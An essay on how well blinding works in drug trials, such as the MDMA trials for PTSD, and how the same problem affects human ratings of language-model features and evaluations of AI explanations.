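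Scores fell by 24.5 points with MDMA and 12.6 with placebo in the first trial, and by 23.7 and 14.8 in the second. The FDA had agreed to count a fall of 10 points as a response to treatment. In a briefing document for its outside advisers, however, FDA (2024) called such studies "nearly impossible to blind". At the agency's request, the company had asked patients at the end of the second trial what they thought they had taken:

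| Patient's answer | Received MDMA | Received placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Positive it was MDMA | 41 | 2 |
| Thought it was MDMA | 8 | 7 |
| Could not tell | 2 | 2 |
| Thought it was placebo | 0 | 14 |
| Positive it was placebo | 1 | 19 |

In the MDMA group, 94% correctly guessed which treatment they had received, as did 75% of the placebo group. The Simple index, which compares how often the two groups named the same treatment, was 0.77 in this trial and 0.14 in the heart-scan trial.

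The company had used interviewers who saw patients only by video and did not know their treatment or which visit it was. This guards against the interviewers' expectations, but the scores depend on what patients say about their symptoms, and the patients mostly knew what they had taken.

The formula for bias from the first section shows how much this could matter. If we treat every guess as certain and "could not tell" as 50%, patients gave MDMA an average probability of 96% when they had received it and 23% when they had not. Certainty about having taken MDMA instead of placebo would then have to be worth about 12 points to produce the whole 8.9-point difference in the second trial. That is a large effect but a possible one, unlike the equivalent figure in the heart-scan trial. If certainty were worth 5 points, it would produce 3.7 of the 8.9.

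The FDA anticipated this problem and in 2016 suggested niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush, or a low dose of MDMA as the control. The company replied that niacin could worsen symptoms and that low doses had made some earlier patients more anxious. This objection is reasonable on scientific as well as ethical grounds, since a control that makes patients worse would exaggerate the drug's benefit. In 2017 the agency accepted an inert placebo but warned that it still had doubts about the blinding.

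In June 2024, the advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the drug to be effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024). Many of the nine mentioned unmasking and patients' expectations. The other two shared these concerns but thought the effects were too large to dismiss.

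The agency rejected the application that August and published its letter to the company in September 2025 (HCPLive, 2025). In the letter, it objected that about 40% of the patients had taken MDMA before (FDA, 2025). Such patients are more likely to recognise the drug and to expect it to help. Unmasking was only part of the agency's case, as it also wanted better evidence on safety and on how long the benefit lasts.

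In its training material, the company told staff not to record positive effects as adverse events. This was a safety problem, and it also made blinding harder to assess, because a record of which patients felt euphoric, and when, would have helped show who could recognise the drug from its immediate effects.

For a new trial, the FDA recommended recruiting few or no people who had used psychedelics, measuring expectations at the start, and considering a low-dose control group. It also asked the company to find out at the end whether patients, raters and therapists had worked out which treatment each patient received.

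### Other ways to hide a drug that people can feel

In *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, patients received either niacin or psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, and niacin evidently did not feel similar enough to leave them in doubt. A year later, 16 of 17 patients in the psilocybin group and all 16 who answered in the niacin group correctly guessed which one they had received. Their average confidence was at least 9 out of 10.

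The trial's blinded rater correctly guessed the treatment of 27 of 34 patients, both on day 8 and after a year. The rater may have noticed who had recovered, or patients may have accidentally given hints. Depression scores differed significantly between the groups up to day 42 but not after a year, when nearly all the patients still knew their treatment. If patients' beliefs about their treatment had produced the early difference on their own, those beliefs must have lost their effect by one year even though they were just as strong.

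A smaller dose is easier to hide. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants received a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD and 20 micrograms of LSD in separate sessions. At the end of each session, they guessed which they had received. They correctly identified the 20-microgram dose 61% of the time and the 10-microgram dose 38% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. However, a dose that participants can't detect may have no therapeutic effect.

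Researchers can also make a treatment harder to guess by giving participants more possibilities to consider. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose*, researchers told healthy volunteers that they might receive a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and a stimulant, but gave everyone either psilocybin or a placebo. A volunteer who felt slightly strange would have several possible explanations, though this method depends on misleading people. *Adapted Massed Exposure Therapy Enhanced with MDMA for PTSD (aMETEMP)*, a protocol for treating US veterans, takes a milder approach in which participants do not know how many groups there are or which doses are possible. They also report their expectations before treatment.

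Other trials still mainly control what the capsule looks like. In *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting*, the placebo matched a 25-milligram dose of psilocybin in appearance, weight, texture and smell. The researchers also balanced the groups for past psilocybin use. But they only began asking patients which group they thought they were in partway through the trial, so they could assess blinding for only some patients.

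Another approach is to make both groups equally aware of their treatment. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* describes an analysis that compared psychedelic trials with trials in which depressed patients knew they were taking an ordinary antidepressant. The analysis found no significant difference in depression outcomes. But the patients, the amount of therapy and the timing of the measurements differed between the trials, so the result is not good evidence that the treatments work equally well.

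### What a correct guess means

David Sackett, a physician who helped found evidence-based medicine, argued in a 2004 letter to the *BMJ*, *Turning a blind eye*, that researchers should not test blinding at the end of a trial, because by then people have a hunch about whether the treatment worked. Suppose 60% of patients recover on a drug and 40% on placebo, and everyone guesses "drug" if they recovered and "placebo" if they didn't. In both groups, 60% will guess correctly, even though nobody noticed a side effect or saw a label. Bang's index will be 0.2 in each group, which is the conventional cutoff. Sackett preferred to test before a trial whether people could tell the treatments apart.

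Some researchers have responded by asking participants the reasons for their guesses. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, patients gave their reasons after nine weeks of treatment. Of the 26 who correctly guessed placebo, 12 mentioned only a lack of improvement and 8 also mentioned having few or no side effects. Of the 18 who correctly guessed pramipexole, 6 mentioned improvement and another 5 mentioned improvement and side effects. At least 31 of the 44 correct guesses therefore depended partly on whether the patient felt better, as Sackett would have expected.

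The researchers concluded that patients in the pramipexole group could not identify their treatment, because only 44% guessed correctly. That figure counts "unsure" answers as wrong guesses. Among the patients who made a guess, 55% of the pramipexole group and 24% of the placebo group named pramipexole. This gap of 31 percentage points is more than twice the gap in the heart-scan trial.

Asking patients why they guessed as they did doesn't settle whether this gap is harmful. A patient might recognise the drug from mild nausea in the first week, become hopeful, feel better and then truthfully say that they guessed from the improvement. People may also not know what prompted their guess. The answer options can be ambiguous too. In the MDMA trial, 45 of 52 patients in the drug group attributed their guess to a "positive mental or emotional effect", which could mean euphoria during the session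 or relief from their symptoms weeks later.

Sackett's explanation also cannot account for better-than-chance guessing when a treatment has no effect. In the trials by Lensen and colleagues, scratching the womb did not raise the chance of pregnancy. Yet among the women who guessed, 83% of those who had the real procedure guessed that they had received it, compared with 36% of those who had the sham. Pregnancy cannot explain this 47-percentage-point gap if the procedure did not affect it. The women must have felt a difference or picked up cues from the staff.

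Researchers can also ask people to guess the treatment early, before they know how well it has worked. *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study* recommends asking early and repeatedly, and cites analyses in which only 5% to 7% of antidepressant trials had tested their blinding. Asking early suits drugs whose side effects appear before their benefits. For example, a patient with a dry mouth on the third day may suspect they are taking a tricyclic antidepressant long before it improves their mood.

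Asking participants early which treatment they received can miss what they learn later. In the LSD study, participants identified their treatment correctly in 54% of sessions when asked at the end of that day, but in 64% when asked at the end of the study, after they had experienced all three conditions and could compare them. A rater who sees dozens of explanations might likewise gradually learn to distinguish two methods.

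The study of adolescents also recommends adjusting for the guess when analysing the results. This may be useful if the guess is made early. If it is made late, recovery may have caused it, and adjusting for it would then remove part of the drug's real benefit. Splitting the heart-scan results by the cardiologists' answers has the same problem.

Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by asking about side effects separately. Someone other than the outcome assessor can ask every patient about nausea or a dry mouth, without mentioning the treatment. If patients with side effects guess "drug" more often than equally improved patients without them, the side effects are probably revealing the treatment. If side effects make no difference, it is more likely that patients are guessing from how much they improved.

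It can also help to ask undecided people a second time. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include figures from a trial of a cholesterol-lowering statin in which patients who first answered "don't know" had to choose anyway. Among these patients, 48% of those taking the statin and 44% of those taking a placebo chose the statin, so they seemed to have little idea which they were taking.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

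CONSORT has moved towards Sackett's position. In the first checklist, in 1996, its developers asked for evidence that blinding had succeeded. In the 2001 version, they asked researchers to say, where relevant, how they had evaluated its success. The developers removed this request in 2010 because they saw little evidence in favour of such tests and doubted that the answers were valid. They asked instead for a description of how similar the treatments were.

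The 2025 version of CONSORT keeps this approach. Researchers are asked to report who was blinded, how, and how similar the treatments were, but they do not have to test whether the blinding worked. The FDA asked for such a test at the end of any new MDMA trial, so researchers can follow CONSORT and still lack data that a regulator wants. In psychedelic research, where the problem is most obvious, fewer than a third of 112 randomised trials assessed blinding, according to a 2026 review that *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites.

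### How much blinding changes results

The effect of people's beliefs on the result matters more than whether they guess correctly. The Danish researcher Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues have studied this effect in two ways, and the results appear to conflict.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) examined 21 trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio. In a 2013 companion study of outcomes measured on a scale, such as symptom severity, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68%, or 0.23 standard deviations.

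The MetaBLIND study, which Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues published in 2020 as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, was much larger, with 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses (studies that combine trials of the same treatment). Within each meta-analysis, the researchers compared trials with and without blinding and expressed the difference as a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that treatments look better without blinding. For blinding the assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, or practically no average difference.

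Research on active placebos uses the same two kinds of comparison. Cochrane's *Do treatment effects in randomised trials differ when using active placebo* covers trials that included both an active and an inert placebo. In *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials* (2025), Laursen, Broager and colleagues compared trials that used an active placebo with separate trials of similar drugs that used an inert one.

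| What differed | Comparison within trials | Comparison between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Whether assessors were blind | Unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36% (21 trials) | Ratio of 1.01, interval 0.86 to 1.18 (46 meta-analyses) |
| Whether the placebo was active | People did 0.08 standard deviations better on active placebo, interval −0.04 to 0.20 (14 trials) | Ratio of 0.98, interval 0.77 to 1.24 (64 meta-analyses) |

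When blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same patients in a trial, the patients and the treatment don't differ, so the most likely reason for a difference in ratings is that the unblinded assessors know who received which treatment. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and the researchers who do may be those who already expect bias. The two assessors may also see different things, for example if one examines a patient in person and the other looks at a photograph.

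Comparisons between trials cover a broader range of medicine, but blinded trials also differ from unblinded ones in many other ways. *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for schizophrenia* found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations in 19 trials with blinded assessors and 0.29 in 7 trials without them. The extra 0.07 could come from the unblinded assessors or from differences in patients, therapists or length of treatment.

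Comparisons between trials usually have to classify them by the blinding procedure researchers used, whether or not it worked. By that standard, the MDMA trials were blinded. If blinding failed as badly in many other "blinded" trials, comparing them with openly unblinded ones will underestimate the effect of successful blinding.

An average near zero can also result from large biases in opposite directions. Laursen and colleagues estimate that the ratio in a new set of trials could plausibly be from 0.33 to 2.92. In the five trials that had both an active and an inert placebo and that Cochrane rated as having a low risk of bias, people did 0.24 standard deviations better on the active one. That is more than the 0.17 by which antidepressants outperformed atropine, although these five were not typical clinical trials.

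The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Unblinded assessors can be badly biased when an outcome leaves room for opinion, even though blinding makes little difference on average across medicine. Ratings of AI explanations depend heavily on opinion, so they are more like the outcomes in the first set.

### When a better explanation gives itself away

*Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* argues that the hope a patient feels on recognising a drug may be part of how the treatment works, and that researchers should state which effect they want to estimate. A rater's hope, by contrast, cannot make an explanation of an AI system more accurate. Sackett's objection still applies to raters, because those who expect one method to be better will recognise it more often if it is better.

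Suppose a new method and an old one each produce 100 explanations, and 70 of the new ones and 50 of the old ones are accurate according to a separate test, such as whether an explanation helps people predict what the AI system will do. Suppose also that raters judge accuracy perfectly, see no other cue, and guess "new" for every accurate explanation and "old" for the rest. They will guess "new" for 70% of the new explanations and 50% of the old ones. The Simple index will be 0.20, higher than in the heart-scan trial, even though the raters learned nothing from style or layout.

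Comparing guesses among equally accurate explanations can show whether something besides accuracy helps raters identify the method. In this example, the raters guess "new" for every accurate explanation from either method, so the gap between the methods disappears. If they still guessed "new" for 90% of the new method's accurate explanations and only 60% of the old method's, they would be responding to something else, perhaps length, vocabulary, or an aspect of quality that the test did not measure.

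An evaluator can also follow Sackett's advice and test the blinding before the main study. The evaluator can show pairs of equally accurate explanations, one from each method, to people who will not take part in the main study and ask them which method produced which. These people should know the methods as well as the eventual raters do, because experience with a method makes its explanations easier to recognise. The FDA feared that patients who had already taken MDMA would recognise the drug for the same reason.

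## Rating the internal features of language models

A person who rates the features of a language model sees only a page of texts and numbers, which an organiser can redesign more easily than the side effects a patient feels from a drug. However, some of the cues on the page that could unblind the rater are also needed to judge the feature.

### What a rater sees

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers. In one common type, each number is the output of a single neuron. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

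A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of directions, which are its features:

list of numbers ≈ fixed offset + sum of (strength of each feature × direction of that feature)

Features usually outnumber neurons, but only a few have a strength above zero for any one token. Training minimises the error in this sum plus a penalty on the total strength, and the penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

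The penalty also makes the remaining strengths too small. Suppose there is only one feature, its true strength is 1, and the penalty equals whatever strength f the autoencoder assigns. Training then minimises (f − 1)² + f, which is lowest at f = 0.5, half the true value. The gated design from the first section corrects this error, so raters could get a hint about the design from the size of the numbers.

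Raters usually judge a feature from a web page about it. The page shows a histogram of the feature's activation strengths and texts in which the feature is active, with the tokens coloured by strength. It also lists the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next.

One of the features that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training texts but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The share is 98% when the feature's strength is above 5 and only 25% when the feature is barely active. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would think that the feature responds only to Arabic script. The tokens it promotes are mostly pieces of Arabic characters, which supports the same interpretation.

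### One annotator and 412 scores

Bricken and colleagues tested whether people find the features of a small language model easier to understand than its neurons. The model had a single layer of 512 neurons, in which an autoencoder found 4,096 features. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a random selection of features and neurons as a blinded annotator. He and his colleague Nick Turner had written the scoring rubric.

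| What the annotator does | Points |
|---|---|
| Forms an interpretation from the texts and the promoted tokens | none |
| Rates his confidence in it | 0–3 |
| Rates how well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| Rates how well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, checks whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| Rates how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

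The maximum is 14 and not 15, because the one-point item does not apply when all the promoted tokens fit.

The researchers had noticed that many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples, so they divided each neuron's or feature's range of strengths, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from a total of 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12.

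The effective sample is smaller than 412 intervals, because each unit contributed about 2.5 intervals on average and Jermyn judged all of a unit's intervals against the same interpretation. All the scores also depend on one person's judgment.

Under this rubric, the score depends heavily on the annotator's first impression, because a unit gets 0 if the annotator finds no interpretation for the later items to rate. If an annotator suspects within a few seconds that a page belongs to a neuron and stops looking for a pattern a little sooner than usual, a neuron that might have earned 5 points after another minute's thought would get none. The annotator would not have marked anything down and might sincerely believe the score was fair.

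This probably happened at most occasionally, and it could not explain the whole result. Even if Jermyn had recognised every neuron, believing that a unit was a neuron would have had to lower its score by about 12 points out of 14 to explain the whole result. That is the difference between a confident, specific and well-supported interpretation and no interpretation at all.

Features also did better than neurons in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to judge which tokens the unit promotes, from a list in which half the tokens were random. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test may have its own bias, because the eight worked examples that Claude received were all explanations of features and may have prepared it better for features than for neurons.

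### What could give a neuron away

The rubric does not include a step for guessing whether a unit is a neuron or a feature, so the scores do not show how often Jermyn could have told them apart. The cues below are inferred from how the two kinds of unit work, not from a test with raters.

A neuron's output and a feature's strength come from different calculations, so their typical values need not match. An organiser can remove this cue to the unit's type by dividing all of a unit's values by its maximum. Bricken and colleagues did something similar when they gave Claude every activation as a whole number from 0 to 9. Rescaling hides a unit's absolute strength, which can matter for its importance to the model, but it preserves the pattern of strong and weak responses that a rater needs to judge whether the unit has a single meaning.

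In this model, both neurons and features passed through a function that replaces negative values with zero, so raters could not tell them apart by sign. Many other language models use a smoother function that lets a neuron's output fall slightly below zero. If raters compared those neurons with features from a standard autoencoder, which never have negative strengths, one minus sign would identify a neuron with certainty. Displaying negative values as zero would prevent this, but raters would lose a little information, since the model does use those values.

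**How often the unit fires** is a stronger cue and harder to remove. In random texts, 54% of a neuron's values were zero on average, compared with 88% of a feature's. In a random extract of nine tokens, the length that the feature pages display, a neuron would therefore be active on about four tokens and a feature on about one. (Elsewhere Bricken and colleagues say that features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, which would make the contrast much greater.) The colouring of the texts would show raters this difference even without a printed percentage.

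If the organiser coloured only one token in each extract, the rater couldn't see whether neighbouring tokens also activate the unit, and so couldn't tell whether it responds to a particular word or to the whole passage. The rubric allows up to 3 points for a specific interpretation, so hiding the other colours would remove some of the evidence for that score. A high firing rate also doesn't prove that a unit is bad, because a feature that responds to every noun would fire very often and still be easy to understand.

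A unit that fires on nearly half of all tokens has a different histogram from one that almost never fires. The histogram can also distinguish between autoencoder designs. Some newer designs set every activation strength below a threshold to zero, so their histograms should have a gap between zero and the smallest remaining value. A standard autoencoder has no such threshold, so its values run all the way down to zero. Someone who has built both could tell them apart at a glance if the gap is wide enough to see.

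A histogram informs a rating mainly by showing a feature's weak activations, which are often noisy. Texts that activate the feature weakly are more direct evidence, because the rater can check whether they fit the interpretation. If the page includes such texts, an organiser can leave out the histogram and lose little information.

Splitting a feature's range into eleven equal intervals between zero and its maximum can reveal that a design uses a threshold. If the threshold is more than an eleventh of the maximum, the lowest interval contains no examples and its row is empty. Dividing the examples by strength into equal-sized groups would fill every row.

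Features that rarely fire may also have too few examples to fill the page, which leaves gaps. Excluding these features would remove the cue but bias the comparison. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features that fire extremely rarely, almost none of which were interpretable, so leaving them out makes the autoencoder look more interpretable than it is. It is better to show the same small number of examples for every unit and to report how many units had too few.

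The most informative cue may be the mix of unrelated text in the examples, which nobody can remove. The study's premise was that neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so an annotator who sees citations, dialogue and Korean on one page has a good reason to think they are rating a neuron. Like patients who guess their treatment from their recovery, the annotator is guessing from the quality that the rating is supposed to measure. The guess does no harm if the annotator has already examined the examples properly, but it does if a quick impression of a jumble stops them from looking for a subtler pattern.

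Bricken and colleagues published the pages for all their features and neurons and invited readers to repeat the exercise, so someone could still run the kind of test that Sackett recommended for drug trials. They could rescale the numbers, remove the histograms, and ask people who know both features and neurons to tell them apart. Repeating the test with the original pages would show how much the original numbers and histograms help people do this, and whatever accuracy remained after the changes would come from the texts and promoted tokens.

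### Comparing methods that differ less

By 2024, researchers had moved from comparing features with neurons to comparing different feature designs. The differences between designs were much smaller, so a modest bias mattered more.

| Comparison | Raters | Features or autoencoders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated and baseline autoencoders | 5 for one model, 7 for another | 150 and 192 features | Gated 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2 |
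| JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders | 5 | Features from 81 autoencoders | Similar |
| Transcoders and autoencoders | The researchers | 50 features of each | 41 and 38 interpretable |

The gated comparison was the most careful statistically. For each part and layer of the model, every rater judged equal numbers of gated and baseline features, and the analysis compared each rater's gated scores with their own baseline scores. This cancelled out differences in how harshly raters scored. It would not cancel out a rater's belief about which design a feature came from, because that belief would affect the two sets of scores differently.

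The advantage was also unclear in each model alone. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports a 90% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma. The p-value for the two models combined was 0.06.

Readers can also use the paper to estimate how much the scale of the numbers could have revealed. The baseline autoencoders' reconstructions were typically about 18% too small in Pythia's attention layers, which move information between tokens, but only about 4% too small in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. The gated autoencoders' reconstructions were close to the right size in both places.

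An 18% difference would be hard to notice on a single page, because features in the same autoencoder probably differ from one another by far more than that. A rater would have to know what value is normal for that part of the model. The study's debugging error is therefore more important than it first appears, because the only features whose place in the model the raters knew were Gemma's attention features. Most raters would have had eight of these, four from each design. If Gemma's baseline autoencoders had the same weakness as Pythia's, small numbers would have been most informative, and easiest to compare, in this batch. An analysis without those features would have shown whether the batch affected the results.

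Other cues in this comparison were probably weak. The baseline autoencoders had 50% more features, to make up for the extra computation that gated ones need in training. With the same number of features active per token, a baseline feature would fire two thirds as often as a gated one on average. But firing rates vary so much between features that a rater could learn little from this difference.

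Blank pages could have revealed more about which design a feature came from. Many features in an autoencoder never fire, which would leave their pages blank, and the two designs differed in how many they had. In one layer of Pythia's residual stream, 37% to 68% of the features in the smaller baseline autoencoders were alive, compared with 63% to 83% in the smaller gated ones. If an organiser drew features at random without checking that they fired, raters would see more blank pages from the baseline. Raters would be right to answer "No" for interpretability on those pages, but they would also learn which design they were looking at.

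The paper's introduction calls this a "double-blind study." Its description of the method explains how the raters were blinded to the source but does not mention the analyst, János Kramár, who also designed the study. It also doesn't mention asking raters to guess the source. Adding that question would have required 342 extra clicks, and the answers would have given a direct estimate of the gap in beliefs, for which the first section had to use a made-up figure.

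*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared the gated design with two others. JumpReLU autoencoders set any feature strength below a threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Five raters judged features from 81 autoencoders, which covered the three designs at three layers and three sites in the model. They found the designs similarly interpretable.

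In this comparison, one cue to the type of autoencoder was also evidence of quality, but it was too rare to matter much. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated ones did, and such features in JumpReLU autoencoders tended to be less interpretable. A rater who knew this could tell that such a feature probably didn't come from a gated autoencoder, but hiding its firing rate would hide a real weakness. These features made up less than 0.06% of the features in an autoencoder. A random sample of 400 features would contain less than 0.24 of them on average, so most samples of that size would have none. A small rating study therefore provides almost no information about how common they are.

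In the transcoder comparison, single-token features made up 16 of the autoencoder's 38 interpretable features but only 6 of the transcoder's 41. Nobody could have used this difference as a cue with confidence before the results were known. Suppose a rater in a repeat of the study knows about it and guesses "autoencoder" for every single-token feature and "transcoder" for the others. If the proportions stay the same, the rater will guess "transcoder" for 35 of the transcoder's 41 features and 22 of the autoencoder's 38. The Simple index would be 0.27, almost twice the value in the heart-scan trial.

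Blinding can therefore get weaker as a field publishes more about its methods, even if every study displays its features in the same way.

### Tasks with a right answer

Another approach is to ask raters to predict which new texts will activate a feature, instead of asking for their opinion. A rater who understands what the feature responds to should be able to do this, and the model's activations show whether the predictions are right.

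The automated tests that accompanied Jermyn's ratings already worked this way. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from up to 49 examples. In a new conversation, it used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on about 60 other extracts, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real values. Predicting a number for every token is slow and awkward, especially for a person.

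EleutherAI, an open research group, describes two simpler tasks for AI judges. In "detection", the judge reads an explanation and a few texts and says which texts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge says which texts are marked correctly. People could do both tasks without knowing anything about autoencoders.

By 2026 some researchers had dropped the written explanation as well. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if the person can't describe the difference. In a simple version, a rater would see five texts, four of which activate the feature, and pick the odd one out. A rater who sees no pattern would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

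In three behavioural experiments with image-recognition networks, 481 participants gave 16,835 responses about neurons and about the directions that autoencoders and similar methods find. The directions were consistently easier to interpret than the neurons, and the difference grew in deeper layers. These networks are very different from Anthropic's small language model, but the finding makes it less likely that the 2023 result was peculiar to one annotator who had helped to write the paper and the rubric.

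A task with a right answer removes the most obvious effect of a rater's sympathies. A rater who believes in the new method can answer "Yes" instead of "Maybe" when asked whether a feature is interpretable, but that belief doesn't change which answers are correct on a task with a right answer. All raters also share the same definition of success, whereas they may disagree about whether a feature is "interpretable" or "maybe interpretable".

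Raters can still try harder for one method than for the other. Suppose a rater who tries finds the odd text 70% of the time, for neurons and features alike, and one who clicks at random finds it 20% of the time. If the rater expects nonsense from neurons and clicks at random on three in ten of the pages that look like a neuron's, their score for those pages will be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20%, or 55%. The 15-point gap would look like an objective difference between the methods. Hiding the source therefore remains useful, as does recording how long each answer takes. Paying for correct answers would give the rater a reason to keep trying.

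If the task uses written explanations, bias can also enter when they are written. A researcher who knows which method produced each feature may spend ten minutes describing one from their own method and two minutes on one from a rival's. Blinding the rater does not prevent this, so the writer needs to be blinded too. Tasks without explanations avoid the problem.

The choice of texts can affect the result even more than the choice of rater. If someone wrongly explained the Arabic feature as responding to any language other than English, the explanation would do very well in a detection task with random texts as the alternatives. It fits all the Arabic texts and correctly rules out most of the random ones, because they are in English. Only a text in another language, such as Russian or Hebrew, would expose the mistake, and a small random sample may not contain one.

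The neuron whose activity most resembles this feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An explanation that says so would be right for the neuron and wrong for the feature, yet it could get nearly full marks for both. An evaluator can prevent this by adding near misses, such as texts in other scripts. But if the person choosing the near misses knows which method each explanation came from, they can make them harder for one method than for the other. Choosing them by a fixed rule, before anyone looks up the sources, would avoid this.

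The selection of texts can greatly affect the scores. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted Claude's predictions to match ordinary text, many of the features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Features fire so rarely that almost all of the weight went to texts in which they did not fire, so even a few false alarms lowered the scores sharply. The researchers did not treat this as the fairer measure, because it rewards explanations of when a feature does not fire. Their reasoning is sensible, but two scoring rules, both based on right answers, can still score the same features quite differently. The evaluator should therefore fix the rule before seeing which method it favours, as with the analyst's choice of which features to exclude.

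Cost has been another obstacle, because crowd workers make mistakes and each feature needs many judgements. To save money, many evaluations have shown people only the examples that activate a feature most strongly, which makes a neuron with several meanings look as if it has one. Newer techniques reduce the number of examples needed about 13-fold by selecting the most informative ones, and the number of ratings per example about threefold by combining noisy answers statistically. Together they cut the cost about 40-fold, so evaluators can afford to include weaker activations.

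High accuracy on these tasks doesn't show that a feature is worth understanding. A feature that responds to one word, whatever the context, is among the easiest to predict. The autoencoder in the transcoder comparison would score higher because of its 16 features of this type, although the researchers had identified them as a possible weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated scores are often similar for trained and untrained networks.

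## Placebo explanations and features from random networks

In 1978, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which a stranger asked people at a university photocopier to let them go first. When the stranger had five pages to copy, 9 of 15 people agreed if given no reason, and 15 of 16 agreed if the stranger claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to almost everyone at a photocopier, 14 of 15 agreed.

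When the request was to copy 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. About 24% of people agreed with or without it, compared with 42% of those told that the person asking was in a rush. Langer's team proposed that people consider the content of a reason carefully only if something prompts them to (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, *Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025).

Malin Eiband and colleagues applied this idea to AI in 2019, using a prototype app that recommended food. Placebo explanations for the recommendations raised users' trust about as much as real ones did, but the study was too small to show that the two were equally effective. Shymanski and colleagues also describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which placebo explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human but not when they thought they came from a machine.

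### What a comparison with no explanation cannot show

If people make better decisions when an AI system explains its answers, comparing them with people who get no explanations cannot show whether the content of the explanations is responsible. People who get explanations also have more to read, spend longer on each case, and see a system that appears to be trying to help. They know that they are getting explanations, so they are not blinded, and any of these differences could affect their decisions.

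A placebo explanation removes the content and keeps the rest, like an active placebo in a drug trial. With three groups, an evaluator can split the total effect in two:

real − none = (placebo − none) + (real − placebo)

The first bracket is the effect of having something that looks like an explanation, and the second is the effect of replacing it with a real one.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) criticises the usual practice of comparing an explanation with no explanation, on the grounds that almost any coherent explanation should make users more satisfied. The researchers tested this on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, who solved chess puzzles with an AI assistant. After a wrong move, the assistant recommended the best move. One group also got a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and another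 got an "actionable" explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All the groups then solved test puzzles without help.

The placebo group did better than the group without explanations during practice, but had the lowest average test score of the three groups, significantly below the group with actionable explanations. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups, although having an explanation was expected to raise it.

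That may be partly because the screen blurred whenever an explanation arrived, which Shymanski and colleagues suspect annoyed participants. People without explanations did not see the blurring, so its effect was included in the comparison with no explanation but not in the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

### When people like an explanation that does not help

The same researchers then chose a task unfamiliar to most participants, deciding when Americans should start claiming their state pension. They recruited 189 people through Prolific and split them into three groups of 63. Participants completed 10 practice scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. Two of the groups also read an explanation each time. All participants then completed 10 test scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

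For a person who should wait until 70 to claim benefits, the placebo explanation was that waiting would produce the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore claim later to get higher monthly payments, a rule that a participant could apply to the next case.

In the test, participants' average error was 2.87 years without explanations, 3.05 with placebos and 2.52 with actionable explanations. Error was significantly lower with actionable explanations than with placebos. The difference between actionable explanations and no explanations was not significant for error (p = 0.07), but it was when the researchers measured performance by the size of the bonus.

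The placebo group's results do not seem to be due to having less text. In the three example pairs that Shymanski and colleagues publish, the placebos have 14, 33 and 53 words, and the corresponding actionable explanations have 16, 19 and 45.

Participants in both groups were about equally satisfied with the assistant. This finding is narrow because two of the three statements behind the satisfaction score were about enjoying the assistant or the collaboration. On a separate set of statements about how much the explanations had helped, the study could not establish whether the groups differed or were equal.

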